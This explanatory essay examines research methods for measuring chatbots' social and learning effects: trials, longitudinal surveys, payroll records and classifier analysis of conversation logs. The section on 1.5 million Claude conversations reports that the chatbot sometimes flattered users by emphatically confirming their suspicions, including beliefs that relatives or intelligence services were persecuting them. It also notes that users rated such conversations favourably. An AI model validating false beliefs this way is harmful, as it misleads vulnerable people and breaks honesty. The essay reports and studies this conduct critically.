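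Participants' reported mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Both should have improved too if people had been trying to please the researchers or were simply glad of the money. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* offers some further reassurance, since its participants correctly guessed what the researchers expected but did not appear to change their answers. However, those experiments used short tasks, such as an economic game. Over a fortnight, an expectation can change what people do as well as what they report. For example, someone who thinks the point of giving up AI is to see more of other people may ring a friend for that reason.

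A better control group would give up something else. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a trial in which some people restricted their digital media and others restricted their water use. Restricting water use takes effort but has no obvious connection with happiness. In an AI trial, the control group could be paid the same $80 to give up online shopping for a fortnight.

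Self-reports may also be inaccurate, and the follow-up survey provides a rare chance to check one against usage records. The fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. The records are noisy and only about half the participants provided them, so they do not prove that people exaggerated. Even so, people's reports of loneliness may be no more accurate than their reports of AI use.

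Participants who used AI when they were supposed to avoid it probably made little difference to the result. As far as the researchers could tell, 81 per cent of the people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey avoided AI throughout, though the researchers could not detect someone using a rival chatbot on a phone. Zhao and colleagues kept the others in the analysis, which dilutes the measured effect. If those others got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 SD.

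Dropout could matter more, because 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey but only 74 per cent of the one-day group did. If the extra people who left the one-day group were ones whose loneliness was falling anyway, it would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed to account for the whole effect. That would be a large difference to develop in two weeks, so dropout might explain part of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it. An analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave produced similar estimates.

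The trial also excluded anyone who would have wanted more than $40 a week to stop using AI. These may be the people who depend on it most.

### Learning, tested with the AI switched off

In a trial of learning, a student using a chatbot can hand in correct answers without having learned anything, a problem that trials of loneliness don't have. If Ruth uses a chatbot to reconcile a set of accounts in half the usual time, her firm can't tell whether she has learned to do the work herself or only how to ask the chatbot. Researchers can tell the difference only by taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test.

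*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments comparing people who used AI with people who went without it. In the first, adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solution to each problem already loaded, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. While they had the AI, its users solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. Without it, they solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

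A flaw in the design inflated that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions, but such people can solve three with GPT-5's help. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so those left in the control group were stronger at maths. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 per cent), or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with a smaller group, the gap was 0.42 SD.

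The second experiment is the most trustworthy of the three, and it still shows some harm. But it took about 15 minutes and tested people seconds after they lost access to the AI. Participants also had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students learned more with AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use only ordinary sources, including Wikipedia and the college library's website, while the other could also use ChatGPT. Both groups then took a test without any help. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD), and in another unaided test a week later they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). They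 also wrote better essays without AI that week (by 0.24 SD).

In the first session, graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 SD better, but a detector also flagged much more of that group's text as AI-generated. Performance with the tool was therefore a poor guide to the students' own ability, because those essays alone couldn't show how much of the improvement was theirs. The later essays suggest that a good part of it came from the students themselves.

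The two sets of experiments probably disagree because people used the AI differently. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they did worse in the final test than those who had asked for hints. Among the students who used AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61 per cent worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9 per cent had it do the work for them. These AI users' advantage in essay writing had disappeared a week later. But that 9 per cent is only about seven students. People in both studies also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start.

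Researchers can settle the matter only by assigning the kind of help students get. In Turkish high schools, Bastani and colleagues compared plain GPT-4 with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of solutions. Liu and colleagues report that practising with GPT-4 lowered students' later unaided scores, and that the hints prevented part of this drop.

### How many people a trial needs

Effects of 0.1 or 0.2 SD are hard to detect. The team at Ruth's company calculated that it needed 1,400 people per version to detect an effect of 0.107 SD. For 0.1 SD, the same formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 1,570 people per group. With that many people, a study has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.1 SD (80 per cent power).

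Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by measuring loneliness at the start of the trial. Much of the variation in loneliness at the end exists because some people were lonelier all along, and a baseline score lets researchers remove that part. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's first and last scores. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and the trial needs about 565 people per group.

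Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that a trial of a given size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest detectable effect, no baseline | Smallest detectable effect, ρ = 0.8 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, chatbot or diary | about 99 | 0.40 SD | 0.24 SD | loneliness down 9%, 2% and 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 312 | 0.22 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.10 SD |
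| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | about 292 | 0.23 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | about 105 | 0.39 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.28 SD, then 0.21 SD |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable because the studies calculated them differently. Zhao and colleagues divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores at baseline, Liu and colleagues by the SD within both groups at the final test, and Contractor and Reyes by the SD in the control group. The student experiment's results are percentages, and converting them to SDs would require knowing how widely the scores varied.

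The null result among the students does not rule out that Sam reduced loneliness by 0.2 SD more than the diary did, which would be twice the effect of giving up AI for a fortnight. As the table shows, the experiment had about a 65 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if ρ was 0.8, and a lower chance if the correlation was weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. Even split into two equal groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 SD or more. The French team aimed in its *Pre-Analysis Plan* for about 4,000 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 SD.

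Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (SD) and found one a third of that size. Measuring people five times helped them detect it. Their p-value of 0.028, if it comes from a two-sided test, implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate. With that precision, the trial had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD.

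### Why small studies exaggerate

When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate is probably too large, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. With a standard error of 0.045, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.045 = 0.088 SD. If giving up AI really reduces loneliness by 0.05 SD, about one in five trials like this one would reach significance, and all of those would overstate the effect by at least three-quarters. Their average estimate would be 0.11 SD, more than twice the true effect.

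The less statistical power a trial has, the more its significant results tend to overstate the effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated that the median power of the trials it covered was 13 per cent, and that a significant result from such a trial would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation in which, at 6 per cent power, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of nearly ten and about a quarter of them pointed in the wrong direction.

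The exaggeration then makes the next study too small. A team that relied on the follow-up estimate of 0.16 SD would recruit about 600 people per group, but if the true effect were 0.05 SD, it would need about 6,300. The trial would probably find no significant effect, and readers would conclude that the original finding was wrong, when the estimate may only have been too large.

Zhao and colleagues named loneliness as a main outcome in advance, so they did not choose it because the result was significant. The results for social support and personal contact point the same way, although they come from the same people and would share any bias in the sample. It is reasonable to believe that giving up AI for two weeks made these people slightly less lonely, and to expect a larger trial to find an effect below 0.10 SD. Even an effect of 0.10 SD would be modest. In the earlier example, it would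 lower the share of people who are severely lonely from 2.3 to 1.8 per cent, or five fewer people per thousand.

### Giving up AI when nobody else does

A participant who gives up AI for two weeks still lives among people who use it. If she asks a colleague about travel expenses, the colleague may tell her to ask the chatbot. Her friends may have got used to sorting out their quarrels with ChatGPT and no longer call her about them. If AI has changed everyone's habits, one person giving it up reverses only a small part of the change, so the trial underestimates AI's effect on people's social lives.

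The error could also go the other way. Ruth's colleague may have time for questions only because a chatbot drafted that morning's letters. If the whole office gave up AI at once, everyone might be too busy to help, and Ruth might be lonelier than before. Allcott and colleagues similarly warned that the effects of many users leaving Facebook together could differ from those of one person leaving.

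Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning whole offices or year groups, so that people who normally talk to each other stop using AI together. This kind of trial needs more people, because those in the same office tend to resemble one another and each additional person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in each office and r is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between offices. With 20 people per office and an r of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. This raises the requirement from 565 to about 1,100 people per group, or about 55 offices willing to give up AI and another 55 for comparison.

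Even then, the staff would go home to families who use AI, and their clients would keep sending letters written by chatbots. Ruth's firm also would not rehire a senior colleague to check the trainees' work just for a two-week experiment.

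## Tracking users and conversations after release

Trials last a few weeks, and most participants use a chatbot, or give one up, because someone pays them to. To learn what happens to people who choose to talk to a chatbot every evening for months, researchers have to observe their ordinary use. They can survey the same people repeatedly, or analyse work records and conversation logs. These methods can cover a year, or millions of people, but they don't assign people at random, so other explanations for the results are much harder to rule out.

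### Surveying the same people again

A longitudinal survey, also called a panel survey, questions the same people in several rounds, called waves. Suppose a researcher surveys people in January and May. She picks out everyone who scored 40 out of 100 for loneliness in January, and finds that those who were using chatbots heavily at the time average 44 in May, while the rest average 41. Their January loneliness can't explain the gap, because they all had the same score. She then picks out people who used chatbots equally often in January, and finds that the lonelier ones use them more by May. Chatbot use could be making people lonelier while loneliness also leads them to use chatbots more.

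*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) looked for both effects over 12 months. (Dunn also worked on the experiment in which students texted a stranger or a chatbot.) According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. In each wave, 26 to 30 per cent said they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

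People who felt more emotionally isolated in one wave tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later, but this second result relied on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. The study is better evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution about both findings because their analysis was exploratory.

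Repeated survey waves deal with reverse causation better than with confounders. For example, a quarrel with her sister in April might make Ruth chat more that week but not make her lonelier until the summer. The May survey would record the extra chatting and the September survey the extra loneliness, so the chatbot would appear to be the cause. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup, and Hedrih reports that these did not lead to more chatbot use. That makes those events unlikely confounders, but a questionnaire can't list everything that might upset someone.

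A survey every four months will also miss short-lived effects, such as when a conversation cheers Ruth up for an evening and leaves her feeling flat for a week. Only 979 of the 2,149 people completed all four waves. If those who became loneliest were the most likely to stop answering, the survey would understate the harm.

### Companion users a year later

In August 2026, Stanford announced a study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). It surveyed them only once, so it can't show that anything worsened.

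Surveys that ask only for people's main reason for using a chatbot can miss most companionship use. In one study, only 11.8 per cent of users chose companionship as their main reason, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among the 237 people who also donated their chat histories, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

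Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, and the difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Yet in the survey answers, people who used the chatbots more, for any purpose, reported higher wellbeing. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to be looking for companionship. Zhang and colleagues accept that low wellbeing may just as easily lead people to companion chatbots as result from using them.

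A second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to answering the question. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person had initially wanted companionship.

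People who were using the chatbots heavily at the time of the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person, but how much people used them at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which continued chatbot use takes the place of human company and wellbeing suffers. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so this interpretation relies on chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing all measured at the same moment. Someone whose closest friend moved away during the year might also see fewer people, use chatbots more and feel worse. The study improves on a single survey because it accounts for people's wellbeing at the start, but it can't show which of the later changes came first.

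The study lost 63 per cent of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers could not contact them there. About 60 per cent of the original group had left, and 439 of the roughly 480 people who remained replied. The people who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start and had reported lower wellbeing than those who didn't return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences statistically, but this can't show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out. They also could not know how Character.AI had changed its chatbots during the year.

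### Payroll records

Some harms show up in administrative data, the records that organisations keep for other reasons, such as payrolls, school results and hospital admissions. If Ruth's firm decides not to hire a trainee next year, surveying chatbot users won't identify the person who didn't get the job, but the payroll will show one fewer employee.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment after ChatGPT's release. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13 per cent in relative terms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks that affected whole firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result.

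In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI on whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbot use on either, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

Both studies could be right. Employers can stop recruiting beginners without cutting the pay of anyone they already employ, and a study of people in work could easily miss this. The two countries also have different labour markets. Another weakness of the American payroll records is that they don't show who used AI. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, and the most exposed occupations may have lost beginners for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic.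 Payroll records can reveal a change early and on a large scale, but researchers need to link them to records of actual AI use before they can say what caused it.

### How models label conversations that nobody reads

The most detailed records of chatbot use are the conversations themselves, which companies hold. No team could read millions of them, and users would object to people reading them. Companies therefore have language models read the conversations and show researchers only the totals.

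According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a project with MIT that began in 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on classifiers. Here, a classifier is an instruction for a language model to answer a narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie".

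The system first discards conversations that are not in English. The model then answers five broad questions about each remaining conversation, including whether it suggests loneliness or dependence. If all five answers are no, as they would be for a conversation only about tax, the process stops. If a user has said that nobody else understands her, the model goes on to whichever of 20 narrower questions are relevant, such as whether she is seeking support or expressing affection. The system stores the answers, but not the conversation, under an internal code for the user's account. Researchers can see what share of a user's conversations received a yes to each question without reading the conversations.

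Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations. They focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Each day, they added that day's 1,000 most active voice users to the heavy-use group. They also received 4,076 replies to a short survey.

Even among the heavy users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations. People who agreed in the survey that ChatGPT was a friend also triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels measure something real, although only about 400 people both answered the survey and had enough conversations in English.

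Because the labels carried an account code, the researchers could follow about 6,000 heavy users over three months. They fitted a line to each person's daily results and found that emotional content was flat or falling for most people and rising for a small minority. The falls may be partly an artefact of selection, because people entered the group on a day when they were using ChatGPT exceptionally heavily and would tend to drift back towards their usual habits. The rises are just as hard to interpret, because Phang and colleagues did not know whether these users had lost a job or a partner. They ran the randomised trial with MIT, covered earlier, to try to fill that gap.

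### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI used similar methods to estimate how many of its users might be in trouble. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users at the time, these rates came to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people respectively. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

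These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many users would have been in crisis without it. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, OpenAI would need to know how many of its users would have been in crisis anyway, and it can't learn that from its logs.

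A weekly rate also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same 0.15 per cent of users are unusually attached every week, the group is small but its members may be in serious difficulty. If different people show signs of attachment each week, up to 7.8 per cent of users could be affected in a year (52 × 0.15), most of them briefly. OpenAI could tell these cases apart by following accounts over time, as Phang and colleagues did.

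OpenAI says its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time when they judged whether replies to distressed users were acceptable.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

OpenAI's classifiers mostly look for a user's distress or attachment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot might reduce people's control over their own lives. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

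The researchers say that a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves her with false beliefs, with moral judgements that are not really her own, or with actions that go against her values. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether her sister is manipulative. The chatbot could distort her view of reality by saying that the sister is plotting against her. It could replace Ruth's judgement with its own by saying that the sister is toxic and doesn't deserve forgiveness. Or it could write the message that ends the relationship, which Ruth sends unchanged. A transcript rarely shows what Ruth values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe. They also rated four warning signs: vulnerability, attachment, dependence, and treating the chatbot as an authority.

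A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest and wrote a short description of the behaviour in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers read these summaries and the counts. This method protects Ruth better than a system that stores labels against her account, but it also prevents anyone from following her from one conversation to the next. Sharma and colleagues therefore couldn't see whether mild problems built up over months.

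Severe cases were rare. The model found severe potential to distort reality, the most common kind, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

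When Claude distorted reality, it more often did so by agreeing emphatically with something the user already suspected than by inventing facts, which was rare. The user then built on the agreement. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, people sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

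In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the model found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent it found signs of a regretted or inauthentic action. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the model may also have inflated the figures by flagging conversations in which nothing went wrong.

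The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to find out how users felt about such conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. The share fell below average only in conversations with signs of distorted judgements or actions, which often included expressions of regret. People evidently can't report a false belief while they still hold it. A company that trained its model on these ratings could therefore repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o. However, the ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful replies, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

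### Why most flags can be wrong

Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Suppose this number is correct and a company builds a classifier that catches 90 per cent of these conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 76,000 | 68,400 |
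| Not severe | 99,924,000 | 99,924 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 168,324 |

Only 68,400 of the 168,324 flags are right, or about 41 per cent. The classifier rarely makes a mistake, but harmless conversations outnumber severe ones by more than a thousand to one, so its false flags outnumber the real cases. Statisticians call the share of real cases in a population the base rate, and the lower it is, the less likely a flag is to be right. If half of all conversations were severe, 99.9 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be right.

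If the company just counted flags, it would report more than twice the true number of severe cases. The 76,000 figure is uncertain for the same reason, because it also comes from a classifier. If that classifier caught 90 per cent of severe cases and never flagged a harmless conversation, the true number would be about 84,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations, about 50,000 of the 76,000 flags would be mistakes, and the true number would be about 29,000.

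Readers need the rate of false alarms for severe cases to know which is closer. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of their model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but the test is easy to pass on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for everything except the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

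A company can reduce false alarms by checking every flagged conversation with a second classifier. If that classifier were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep about 61,600 of the real cases and only about 100 of the false ones. In practice, their mistakes would be related. For example, both might wrongly flag a user who is writing a thriller about government surveillance, for the same reason. People therefore have to check a sample too, which they can do without invading anyone's privacy by using conversations that users have agreed to share.

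### When everything changes at once

An early warning system has to detect change, but a classifier's error rates often vary from month to month, so a trend is not necessarily more reliable than a single estimate. Suppose a new model writes more warmly, and the classifier in the example starts to misclassify this warmth as dangerous agreement in 0.2 per cent of harmless conversations instead of 0.1 per cent. Flags rise by 59 per cent, although no more users are in trouble. False alarms can also hide real changes. If the number of severe cases doubled while the classifier's error rates stayed the same, flags would rise by only about 41 per cent.

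The rate of worrying conversations can also change because users discuss different topics. Suppose that 8 per cent of conversations about relationships are worrying, compared with 1 per cent of all others. If conversations about relationships grow from 5 to 10 per cent of the total, the overall rate rises from 1.35 to 1.7 per cent, even though the chatbot responds as it did before.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to look for a trend, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used the rated conversations, which went back to late 2024. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the following year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers applied the same classifiers to the whole period, so a change in measurement can't explain the rise. The rate also rose within the riskiest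 subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation.

Several explanations remain. The new models may have behaved worse, people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. If better models make fewer simple errors, fewer people click thumbs-down over broken code, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause, but they note that it was gradual, whereas a faulty model would more likely have caused a sudden jump on its release date.

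A company could separate these causes if it planned ahead. It could run old and new models on the same prompts to see how the model's behaviour had changed, and run each new classifier on a fixed archive of old conversations, with the users' permission, to see how the measurement had changed. It could also follow a fixed group of consenting users, so that newcomers didn't alter the average. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures six months or a year after its October estimates, to show whether the harms had become less common. Without these checks, a fall from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent could mean healthier users, a more careful chatbot or a stricter definition.

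### Who can see the records

Only the companies have the full records, and they decide what to study in them and whether to publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing unflattering results and for releasing the instructions they gave their classifiers, which another company could use on its own chatbot's conversations. But outside researchers can't check the published rates because they can't see the conversations behind them.

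Some researchers have obtained chat histories without going through the companies. In the first Character.AI study, participants could install a browser extension that exported their chats, then remove anything sensitive before sharing them. Only 237 of the 1,131 participants shared their chats. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), these donors were more likely to be single, confided more in the chatbots and had lower wellbeing than other participants. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table indicates that they were less intensive, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

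Other researchers study public posts. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the Reddit posts of people who used companion chatbots such as Replika. They matched these users with similar people and compared how each group's posts changed over time, which is a stronger method than studying users alone. They found mixed effects. Their method needs nobody's permission, but it covers only people who post on Reddit, and someone who starts posting about a chatbot may have changed in other ways around the same time.

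Governments could require chatbot companies to give outside researchers access to their records. Platformer notes that the EU already requires social media companies to share data with researchers, though in October 2025 it accused Meta and TikTok of breaking those rules. Chatbot records would need stricter protection, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Researchers could choose the questions, check the classifiers' accuracy on conversations that users had donated, and receive only the totals, so they wouldn't necessarily have to read other users' conversations.

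The most useful arrangement would combine the two kinds of tracking. A company could invite a random sample of new users to join a panel when they sign up, before they have formed habits. Those who agreed would answer a short survey every month and let an outside team link their answers to the labels on their conversations. Ruth's survey might then show that she left the running club in the same months that her conversations turned from tax to her sister. The researchers would know what to test in a trial and which kind of user to recruit, though they still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had caused her to leave. They would also need to ask about other chatbots, because if Ruth moved her evening conversations to a rival company's product, she would seem from the records to have recovered.

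## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

Suppose the company behind Ruth's chatbot has spent a year studying the chatbot's affectionate tone. A four-week trial found slightly more dependence among people who had the affectionate version, but the confidence interval almost reached zero. In a panel survey, people who confided in the chatbot more were lonelier four months later, though a third factor could explain both. The number of flagged conversations rose after the last update, perhaps because the classifier made more errors on the new model's style. A large trial could resolve the uncertainty, but it would take another year, and more people form Ruth's habit every month.

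Whether the company should now change the product depends on its evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence of harm must be before anyone tries an intervention. Social media researchers disagree sharply about where to set the threshold, and both camps now apply their arguments to AI.

### Minimum viable evidence

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias, a computer scientist at Cornell, want a lower threshold of evidence for action. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), they argue that digital products now change faster than scientists can assess them. A University of Cambridge account of the paper describes a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving it to independent scientists who lack the data and money to do it quickly. Good causal evidence arrives late or never, which makes it harder for governments to regulate,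 and companies that escape regulation have less reason to study safety. Some executives have allegedly refused to put serious money into safety research without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the work needed to produce it.

Funders add to the delay. Orben explained in a Nature column, *The fight to keep big tech in check*, that grants arrive only once concern about a technology is already high. By then policymakers want answers fast, but good longitudinal data takes years to collect. By contrast, TikTok took only two years after its 2018 launch in Britain to reach 17.7 million monthly users there, or 26 per cent of the population.

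Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms from digital products, much as they already report polluted waterways. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how such a registry might work. It would log early reports of severe incidents without confirming them, and rank the suspected harms by how bad they would be if real. Harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could start designing fixes before any regulator required them.

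A registry like this would be cheap, and it could catch harms to small groups that a survey of the whole population can miss. That makes it suitable for products that behave differently for each user. But like the incident databases described earlier, it would tend to miss harms that build up slowly. Ruth, for example, enjoys her evenings with the chatbot and would report nothing, though her sister might. Reports would also surge after news coverage, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to how common a harm is.

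The second proposal is to test remedies while the search for causes continues. Usually scientists must show that a product causes harm before anyone pays to test a safer design. But a trial that gives half the users a less affectionate chatbot tests the remedy and the suspected cause together. If those users become less dependent than the rest, the company learns that affection contributed to dependence and that reducing it helps. A null result is harder to interpret, since the change may have been too small or come too late for people who were already attached.

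Such tests also have to run long enough to show whether any benefits last. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026) found encouraging short-term results from prompts to reflect on one's use, small barriers to habitual scrolling and lessons in digital skills, but little long-term follow-up.

"Minimum viable evidence" is the proposal that links the others. Policymakers and researchers would agree how much evidence of harm justifies starting to test interventions, and they would lower that threshold if a company obstructed independent research and concealed its own safety testing. Panels of affected people or members of the public could set the threshold, as could "science courts" of experts making rapid assessments. The threshold applies only to testing interventions, which is a much smaller step than imposing them on everyone permanently.

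The rule about obstruction is the most contentious part. A company that withholds data may have found a harm, but it may also be protecting its users' privacy or its trade secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence that the product is harmful. The rule makes more sense as an incentive, because a company that blocks research currently benefits from the lack of proof. Matias and Penney have made a similar argument about the courts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*. They want courts to treat a company's deliberate avoidance of research as evidence of negligence, and to fund independent studies with money from rulings and settlements.

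### The case for a higher standard

Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and his colleagues think acting on weak evidence has already done damage. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), they examined 25 influential reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health. The reviews relied mostly on studies that surveyed people once, and the associations they found varied widely. Many of those studies asked young people to estimate their screen time. Such estimates are inaccurate and lump together homework, bullying and chatting with friends. Przybylski and his colleagues expect the same mistake with AI, where hours of use will mean even less once companies have built AI into most of the apps children use.

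They argue that governments turned this research into policies that did not work. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m., with criminal penalties for platforms that disobeyed, but research suggested the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and one early study found no reduction in heavy play.

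Mistaken restrictions can also take away benefits. Mansfield and colleagues cite smaller studies in which social media improved the wellbeing of LGBTQ people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. The students who talked to the chatbot Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who kept a diary. A rule that made every chatbot cold would take that relief from people who were in no danger of becoming dependent.

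Mansfield and colleagues also place social media in a long line of media panics, periods of alarm about a new medium. Earlier panics concerned radio dramas, comics, television, video games and Dungeons & Dragons. Orben herself described this history in a 2020 paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*.

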